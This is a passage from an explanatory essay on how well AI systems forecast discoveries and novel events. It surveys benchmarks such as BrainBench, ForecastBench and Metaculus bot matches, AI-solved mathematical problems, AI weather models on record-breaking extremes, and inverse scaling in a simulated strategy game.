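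The closest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift whose passenger cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The model mostly failed, producing plausible imitations of old physics writing, but in one answer it proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta.

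Even a success would have been hard to interpret. Hla chose those observations because we now know they mattered, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other oddities. The lift is an even larger hint, since it was one of Einstein's main steps from special to general relativity, which took him years.

The failure doesn't tell us much about larger models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They planned an intermediate model for the summer of 2026, but in June the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed only versions with 13 billion parameters (talkie-lm). Today's best models are far more capable than the original ChatGPT, and nobody knows how one would do without knowledge of the past century.

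Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that more text would not be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule to a case; induction, which infers a rule from many cases; and abduction, which proposes an explanation for something puzzling. He argues that Einstein had too few observations for induction, and that nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, because deduction needs them first. He concludes that Einstein relied on abduction, which he thinks language models are structurally unable to do. He grants that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

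After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier tried to explain Mercury's irregular orbit in the same way, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit made sense only when Einstein changed the theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were abductions, but they used the familiar concept of a planet. It is much easier to imagine a language model proposing Vulcan than proposing curved space.

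Still, "structurally incapable" is a strong claim to base on one historical case. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. He added that it had also combined ideas already in the literature, and that this was unlike Einstein's leap. So language models can apparently produce some new concepts, at least when someone gives them a precise problem. We don't know whether they could produce one as large as curved space.

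### Predicting how a study will turn out

Unlike with general relativity, scientists usually know what they will measure but not which way the result will go. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether language models could predict such results, using a benchmark called BrainBench. They took 200 recent abstracts from the Journal of Neuroscience and had experts rewrite each one to report a different but plausible result. Neuroscientists picked the real version 63% of the time. Language models averaged 81%, though they were small by today's standards.

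For each model, the researchers computed the probability of both versions and counted the more probable one as the model's choice. The two versions share nearly all their wording, a control that the talkie test lacked. However, a rewritten abstract may read slightly less naturally than the original, and a model might favor the original for that reason, without any knowledge of brains.

A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of uncertainty. On BrainBench, the models were right 81% of the time, which removes about 0.3 bits on average, while the experts were right 63% of the time, which removes about 0.05. The models were clearly better than the experts. But picking the one worthwhile experiment out of a thousand candidates would take about 10 bits, and other scientists had already chosen the experiments used in BrainBench.

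Later work applied the idea to AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would score higher on standard tests. They trained the model on thousands of earlier comparisons and let it search for related papers. It was right 77% of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than chance. On questions about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts, which is about what guessing would give.

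The trained model was right 64% of the time on ideas that no one had published yet. This test is more realistic because no text available to the model could have contained the answers. The model's accuracy suggests that models can predict some research results that do not exist yet, though only modestly better than chance.

### Papers that a language model would not have expected

On BrainBench the less surprising abstract was usually the real one. Across the whole of science, though, the important papers tend to be more surprising than average. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, examined more than two million papers that appeared just after the training of five language models had ended. They scored each abstract by its perplexity:

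perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among eight equally likely ones. Papers on year-end lists of scientific breakthroughs had higher perplexity than others, as did papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising. High-perplexity papers were also over-represented among the most discounted work, and their reviewers more often used words like "perhaps" and "might". A surprising paper is thus more likely than others to be either very good or of little use.

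Zhang and Evans tested whether they were merely measuring odd vocabulary by replacing words in the abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity usually changed by less than half a standard deviation. This is reassuring, but replacing a technical term with a synonym leaves the technical subject unchanged, and a paper that combines two fields will contain unusual sequences of words whether or not it contains a discovery.

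The pattern is also much too weak to identify breakthroughs. Among about 8,000 conference papers, average review scores rose with perplexity, but for at least one model the correlation was only 0.03, which accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Breakthroughs are also rare, which makes them harder to identify. Suppose that one paper in a thousand is a breakthrough, and that 60% of breakthroughs fall in the most surprising fifth of papers. A paper in that fifth would still have only a 0.3% chance of being a breakthrough, three times the overall rate.

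Zhang and Evans found the opposite in the humanities, where the least surprising work was the most cited and celebrated. Perplexity therefore measures distance from what people have already written rather than importance in general, and fields differ in how they reward that distance.

A forecaster that always favours the more expected result will be right most of the time, because most results are ordinary. The two studies suggest that its errors may be concentrated among the few findings that change a field. They don't prove this, since a breakthrough can have a high perplexity while a false version of it has an even higher one. But a good average score on ordinary studies is weak evidence that a model would have foreseen breakthroughs.

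### Making the discovery oneself

An outsider can get around Popper's argument by making the discovery first. AI systems made many discoveries in mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

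AI systems quickly began solving many more open mathematical problems. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported an AI system that had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. On 6 October, the AI company OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were complete solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000.

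The counts don't support the suspicion that the machines were just searching quickly for counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the results by AI and a quarter of those by human mathematicians over the past decade.

Many of the proofs seem to be new combinations of known parts. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The parts were already published, and any mathematician could have tried them on these problems, but with so many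 possible combinations, nobody had.

An outsider that predicts discoveries by making them will foresee some in full detail and others not at all. If a machine proves a theorem in private, it has found something that mathematicians may later discover, but the proof doesn't show whether or when they will look for it. Failed attempts also reveal little about what others will discover. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and results were published on 372, or 9%. For the rest, the attempts don't show whether someone will succeed next year by a method the model missed.

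### Why inventions are harder to anticipate than theorems

Mathematics suits this method unusually well, because nearly everything needed for a proof can be written down and a computer can check the result. Fortune (2026) describes how an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, one afternoon in July. Others had verified the result by the next morning. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen because of errors.

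Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) reports that AI models now solve hard problems in physics, but that theories still need experiments to confirm them. The gap between an idea and its confirmation is wider in medicine. After someone thought of a hormone pill to prevent pregnancy, researchers still had to make the compound, give it to animals, and then follow women for many months to see whether they became pregnant. More computing power can help choose the compound, but it can't shorten women's menstrual cycles. Some teams are now building laboratories in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. These would remove part of this obstacle, but clinical trials would still be needed.

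Inventions also need money, and a forecaster may have to guess where it will come from. Much of the research behind the contraceptive pill depended on one rich supporter, Katharine McCormick, and no one could have predicted from the chemistry that she would start funding it in the 1950s.

Finally, people have to want the result, whereas a theorem is true whether or not anyone uses it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. One of those results is a slightly faster way to compute Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, but it saves so little time that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

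Levine and colleagues suggest several documents for testing vintage models, including Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the modern photocopier. Carlson made his first copy in 1938, but more than twenty companies turned him down, and the first really successful office copier didn't go on sale until 1959. It would be remarkable if a model reinvented xerography from pre-1931 text. To predict the photocopier's effect on offices, the model would also have to predict that the Haloid Company, a small maker of photographic paper, would spend over a decade developing an invention that much larger firms had refused.

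## Forecasting contests between people and machines

Whether a company will start selling a product by a certain date is a typical question in a forecasting contest. The organizers describe something that may or may not happen, set a deadline, and say which source will settle the matter. Contestants answer with probabilities, and after the deadline the organizers score them with rules like those described earlier. In early 2026, for example, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and what a gallon of regular gasoline would cost in April. (It cost $4.103.)

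The drawback of a live contest is the wait for results. Researchers can get scores immediately by backtesting, which means asking a model about events that happened after its training data ended. But answers can leak into a backtest. Developers don't always say when the training data ends, and Chandak and colleagues got inconsistent dates when they asked the models. News searches can also reveal answers, partly because newspapers update old articles. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, set their search tool to return only articles from before each question was written, but still had to remove some later ones. A question's wording can also give the answer away. When Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news reports, over 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer. A live contest avoids these problems because nobody knows the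 answers yet.

### Professionals against bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has held forecasting matches between professionals and bots. It selects the professionals for their record on its platform. The bots are programs that search the news and get forecasts from language models. In the spring 2026 match, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The organizers hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. They chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could join the team through luck on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

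The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave an event an 80% chance, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots would score −29. This score is the difference between the two teams' surprisals, expressed in different units.

| Match | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' (geometric average) |
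|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals clearly won in the spring of 2025. Metaculus calculated that equally good teams would produce such a lead about once in 100,000 matches. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that equally good teams would end up at least as far apart as these did about 94% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equally good. The spring 2026 results, for instance, were compatible with anything from a true lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to one of 2.37 points for the bots.

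In that spring match, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The best bots are much better than the rest. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to anyone, including AI systems. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win the coming elections in Nepal, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build these systems, reports that by 20 August an AI was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished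 first and second when the Cup ended in September. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

With so few questions and so many entrants, the winner has to be lucky as well as good. A high rank in a large field can also mislead when many entrants skip questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but most of the people it beat had answered three quarters of the questions or fewer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had answered more than that.

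### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a measured record of forecasting far better than most. The benchmark uses two types of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from templates and regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, its price is a rough estimate of the event's probability.

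In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events.

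The institute also cautioned that people and machines have answered different questions, because it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable with time. The margins of error overlap substantially, and the institute thinks the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

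Eight days later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human score has not been updated since July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though research has found that teams do better. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that they had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company normally uses at least sixteen.

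A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that the comparison favored the humans, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which benefits from averaging. The complaint was reasonable for single models, but Cassi's system also uses averaging.

Metaculus's matches avoid most of these problems. The professionals answered the same questions as the bots, in the same week, and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. They had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. In July, Good Judgment cited these matches as evidence that people were still far ahead, but that was before Metaculus published the spring 2026 result in September. The case for rough parity on short-range questions therefore no longer depends on the 2024 baseline.

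The company's objection about short horizons still applies. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but it can score only those that have come due, and most of those had short deadlines. All of Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months. Neither contest yet measures how well a machine forecasts the next decade.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows contestants a recent market price for each market question, and they can copy it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

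*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of 527 entries did better than the market price. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, and each test had a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a winner, about 13 would seem to beat it by luck. Dominus therefore applied a standard correction for running many tests, and found that no entry did significantly better than the market price and 442 did significantly worse.

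ForecastBench makes it hard to beat the market, because it compares entries with the market price on the day forecasts are due but shows them a price from ten days earlier. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Each beat the market if one ignores the other 525 tests, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled out these two entries beforehand. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. The best machine and the best people may therefore both forecast slightly better than the market, but the evidence is weak.

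Most systems rely heavily on the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without it, and scores them on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Systems that search the news would probably do better without a price than these simple baselines. Still, a market price summarizes what people already expect, so a system that relies on it will tend to miss the same developments they do.

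Good Judgment describes how the Financial Times backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, which it often cited in its reasoning. Before the September 2025 meeting, the market put the chance of a cut in the low 90s and the AI at one point went below 90%, while superforecasters held at 100%, and the Fed did cut rates. One success doesn't show that 100% was a wise forecast, since a surprise would have given them an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring.

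### Questions that someone has already thought of

Metaculus and ForecastBench don't report how many of their questions concern something unprecedented, and any count would depend on how one classified events. Most of the questions look fairly ordinary. Half of ForecastBench's come from templates, and Dominus found that about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. That leaves roughly a quarter of ForecastBench's questions on which traders were seriously uncertain. Good Judgment quotes two of the market questions, which ask whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both concern familiar quantities, though the July temperature could fall outside its recorded range.

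In the spring, Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated "supply chain risk" on 1 May 2026, and the answer was yes. Few forecasters in 2020 would have thought to ask this. But contestants in 2026 only had to estimate a probability, because someone else had already identified the company, the designation and the date.

The contests also reward people for expecting little to change. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved to no. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice helps the bots achieve a high average score but misleads them on the rare occasions when something unprecedented happens.

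Suppose one question in a hundred concerns an unprecedented event, the event happens, and one team gave it a 10% chance while the other gave it 2%. The team that gave 2% scores 100 × ln(5), or about 161, points lower than the other on that question. This lowers its average by 1.6 points relative to the other team's, which is more than the gap between people and bots in spring 2026. A single question could therefore decide a match, but it would be very weak evidence about which team is better at foreseeing such events.

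Thinking of the right question is a large part of foresight, as MacIntyre's story about the wheel suggests, and these contests don't score it. Good Judgment says that AI systems are still poor at writing questions on complex topics. In its trials, the systems assumed that nonexistent data existed, left it unclear what would count as a yes, and overlooked the political context that made a question useful. Chandak and colleagues built a system that wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and kept the best 52,000. However, it wrote each question from an article that already reported the answer, which is much easier than thinking of the question years in advance.

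### Answers that nobody has listed

Open-ended forecasting removes some of this help because the system must supply its own answer. For example, Chandak and colleagues' model might have to name a company in which the US government will buy a stake of more than 5%. They trained the model, which has 8 billion parameters, on their 52,000 questions, then tested it on 302 new ones from May to August 2025. Its scores were competitive with those of much larger models.

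Their first attempts exposed a problem with the scoring rule described earlier. Under that rule, a model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect a score of at most p². For a guess with a 5% chance of being right, that is 0.0025, so the model gains almost nothing by guessing. A model trained with this rule alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added a point for each correct answer, which raised the maximum expected score for the same guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. This matters for unprecedented events because even the best guess about one will usually have a low probability. A forecaster that answers "Unknown" whenever it is unsure may be well calibrated, but it will never name such an event in advance.

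Another approach is to ask for many possibilities at once. In *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had small language models propose ten possible outcomes for each question, and repeated this sixteen times. When they rewarded a model only for proposals that resembled what had happened, it began to produce repetitive and sometimes broken text. They fixed this by also rewarding variety, but only to the extent that the proposals resembled the real outcome, so that a model could not earn a high reward with varied nonsense.

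Chang and colleagues defined hard questions as those OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got wrong on every attempt, and even an untrained small model outperformed it on them. They suggest that commercial training pushes models towards the most likely events. This may be true, but the choice of questions could explain the result, since almost any other model would have looked good on them. A deeper limitation is that their training gives little reward to a possibility that was reasonable but didn't happen, because there is only one actual outcome to compare it with.

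### Where the forecasts go wrong

A high average score can hide large differences between topics. Karkar and Chopra gave four language models from 2025 the same 150 questions, 25 in each of six fields, without letting them search for news. GPT-5 answered 84% of the geopolitics questions correctly but only 52% of the sports questions. With 25 questions per field, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points, so smaller differences between fields mean little.

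The researchers then gave the models news articles from before each question's date. GPT-4.1's accuracy in finance rose from 40% to 68%, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. Some of the new errors came from giving headlines too much weight. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer when given articles that called a rise to 150% likely. In another case, the question was whether applications for a programme called MATS would open in March, and with the news added, the model interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show.

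High accuracy in geopolitics may not show much foresight either, since a forecaster can often be right by predicting that nothing will happen. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 120 cases of possible escalation in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. The model never predicted an escalation, so it was right 96% of the time but missed all five real ones, including the one in Israel in October 2023. It had only the country's name and the dates. Over a larger set of countries, a simple statistical formula did better using eleven recent measurements and no country names, so there were warning signs that the language model had not been given.

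Missing information also explains many errors in business forecasts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) examined the 100 worst predictions of whether mergers would go through and traced 60 of them to missing, outdated or incorrect information. In one case, the model gave an 81% chance of completion to a deal that later failed. The error arose because the prompt left out a hostile shareholder with more than 30% of the shares, which a careful analyst might have discovered by checking who owned the company.

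*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compared models' forecasts with market prices and checked how well the models remembered related past events. Confident false memories did more harm than gaps in memory, which suggests that recognizing a gap already helps. Searching for more evidence only partly solves the problem. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) observes that forecasting agents that collect plenty of evidence often just merge it into a story. That paper's system instead records a starting probability and how much each factor changes it, which should make an omission easier for a person to spot. The contests score only the final probability, so they don't directly show whether a machine checks for missing information.

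### Forecasting the effects of an action

The questions so far have been about what will happen. Planners also need conditional forecasts, one for each possible course of action. For instance, a government deciding whether to require a vaccine has to compare how many deaths it expects if it does and how many if it doesn't.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose that a recession this year is as likely as not. The opposition wins the election 80% of the time if there is a recession and 30% of the time if there isn't. Next year's economy will be bad with a probability of 70% after a recession and 20% otherwise, whoever wins. Then:

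- P(bad economy next year | opposition wins) = 56%
- P(bad economy next year | opposition loses) = 31%

In this example, the election has no effect on the economy. The opposition appears to damage it because an opposition win is a sign that there was already a recession. A planner needs a causal forecast, which predicts what would happen if someone changed the election result and left everything before it the same. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(X)), to distinguish it from P(Y | X).

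Prediction markets can't directly settle bets on causal questions, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. They can handle ordinary conditional questions, but must refund the bets if the condition isn't met. An AI forecaster can answer both kinds of question because it doesn't need to settle bets. Researchers whom Alexander interviewed suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones, by holding fixed the other factors that might explain the result. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. The method works only if the forecaster includes the factors that matter, and when an action is unprecedented, people may not know which factors those are.

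According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought that machines were still behind top superforecasters on these questions and expected gradual improvement. The institute was preparing another test.

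Some newer results come from simulations, which researchers can rerun after changing one thing. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models a report on a simulated epidemic and asked how many people would become infected if some of the population received a vaccine on day 21. They reran the simulation 1,000 times for each case to find the true range of outcomes. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. Conditional forecasts were weaker in a strategy game. Learning a true fact about the future usually moved the models' forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so on average the forecasts became no more accurate.

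The researchers ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so these results may understate what the models can do. But the vaccine question was easier than many real questions, because the prompt stated that the vaccine cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. Someone planning an untried action would have to estimate its direct effect and everything that follows from it.

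## Tests in which the pattern breaks: record weather, epidemics and booms

Forecasting contests contain too few surprises to show how well a machine forecasts them. Researchers can instead collect cases in which a quantity left its recorded range or a strong trend stopped, and score the forecasts for those cases. Weather is a good place to start, because the physical laws behind it stay the same even when a temperature breaks the record.

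### Record-breaking weather

Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They divided the world's land into grid cells and found each cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period the AI models had learned from. Then they examined the forecasts for every moment in 2018 and 2020 when a cell broke one of these records. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold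 records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave could account for many of the heat records.

Across all the weather in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast range, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, a cap that the equations in HRES do not have.

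Two replies published in October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), argue that the test compared two different kinds of forecast. HRES calculates just one of the ways the weather might develop. An AI model that learns by reducing its squared error forecasts the average of all of them, and that average rarely breaks a record.

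Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that Thursday's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the record is 40°C. When the record is broken on such days, the temperature averages about 41°C, so a forecast of 38°C looks 3°C too low. On days above 42°C, the temperature averages nearly 43°C, and the same forecast looks almost 5°C too low. The error grows with the margin over the record, even though no better single forecast was possible, because the test includes only days that turned out hot.

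A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts, each describing one way the weather might develop. The share that break the record serves as a probability. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, against 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. When London broke its record on 19 July, all the physics-based forecasts from 36 hours earlier were too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. The gap was smaller when forecasts were checked against weather-station measurements, with 62–63% of records above the whole physics-based ensemble and 50–52% above the AI ones.

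Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found that their advantage on heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. Much of this came from fewer false alarms. At the most extreme threshold, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 observations exceeded that threshold, and WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse on those than the physics-based ensemble. The results for wind were mixed. They also repeated the original comparison for 2020 and found that the ranking on temperature records could reverse depending on which of two standard reconstructions of the weather they treated as the truth. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either reconstruction.

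The evidence no longer supports a general rule that AI weather models fail on record-breaking weather, although wind remains a weak point. But a local record is a mild kind of novelty. A temperature that London has never reached would be unremarkable in Seville, and a model trained on global data has learned from Seville's weather too. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because the storm resembled earlier ones in other regions.

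Hurricane tracks fit this explanation because the winds that steer storms recur, even though no two storms follow the same path. The US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind in June 2025, and in that year's season DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts did. In the earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review, AI models predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models did, but tended to underestimate the strength of the most extreme storms.

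### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

AI weather models can do this without representing the laws of physics, and good predictions don't show whether they do. In an extreme example, the predictions of a planetary model by Vafa and colleagues accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Yet when the researchers fitted a formula to the model's force predictions for one sample of solar systems, the formula depended on one body's mass and not on distance. The same procedure did find Newton's law for a comparison model that received the true positions, speeds and masses.

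An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how this can happen. Researchers took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Its original training had done little to make it distinguish between boards that required the same prediction.

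A model without the mechanism can even predict more accurately than one with it. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a network given 100 past positions fitted ellipses, while a network given only two computed forces. The first predicted distant positions more accurately because predictions from a long history are less sensitive to noise, so anyone choosing on past performance would have picked it. If a collision then knocked the planet onto a new orbit, the force-based network should have all the information it needs two positions later, while the other would still be fitting one ellipse to points from two orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model with the mechanism can cope with radically unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

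The same problem arises with anything that grows. "Cases double every week" and "each patient infects two people who are not yet immune" describe the start of an epidemic equally well. Their predictions differ only once people become immune or start avoiding one another, which happens after the forecast has been issued.

### Forecasting a simulated civilization

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tests what language models predict when rapid growth is about to end. It begins with ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues built on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. In each game, five computer-controlled civilizations build cities, collect gold and fight one another. The researchers stop the game at turn 60 and give the language model a report of about 300 lines, mostly tables of each civilization's past and present. They then ask, for example,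 how many cities one civilization, the Komi, will have at turn 240. The game is played on only after the question is set, so no model can have read the answer anywhere.

The model replies with five numbers: its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. If it gives 40 cities as its 90th percentile, it thinks there is a 10% chance of more than 40. The researchers join these numbers into a full probability distribution and score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

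CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of z or less, y is the actual result, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared difference between F(z) and 1[y ≤ z] is a Brier score for the question "Will the result be z or less?" The integral adds up these scores over every possible z, so the rule covers the whole distribution, and a lower total is better.

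Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by general capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared this with the models' ranking as forecasters. A correlation of +1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other. The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, but it fell at longer ranges. At 210 turns it was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to forecast worse, which is called inverse scaling. The margin of error for that figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero. But the negative correlation became stronger when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 families, so it isn't a result of counting near-duplicates.

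The reversal appeared on all four quantities that can collapse (gold, territory, population and cities), but it was statistically significant on its own only for gold. In 91% of the games, a civilization's gold fell by more than 40% from its peak. More capable models still tended to do better on the number of known technologies, which can never fall, and on the overall score.

People might not do any better. When Lee and colleagues gave 24 of the questions to ten people, the group's average forecast scored about the same as giving every possible answer equal probability.

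### Growth that stops

A strategy game has too many moving parts to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues simulated something simpler. They generated 50 epidemics with a standard formula:

new infections per day = β × S × I ÷ N

S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number now infected, N is the population, and β measures how easily the disease spreads. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, S ÷ N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially. The models received 60 days of numbers, with no explanation of what they were, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Between 10 and 90 days after the 60 days ended, a public health measure cut β by 30–70%.

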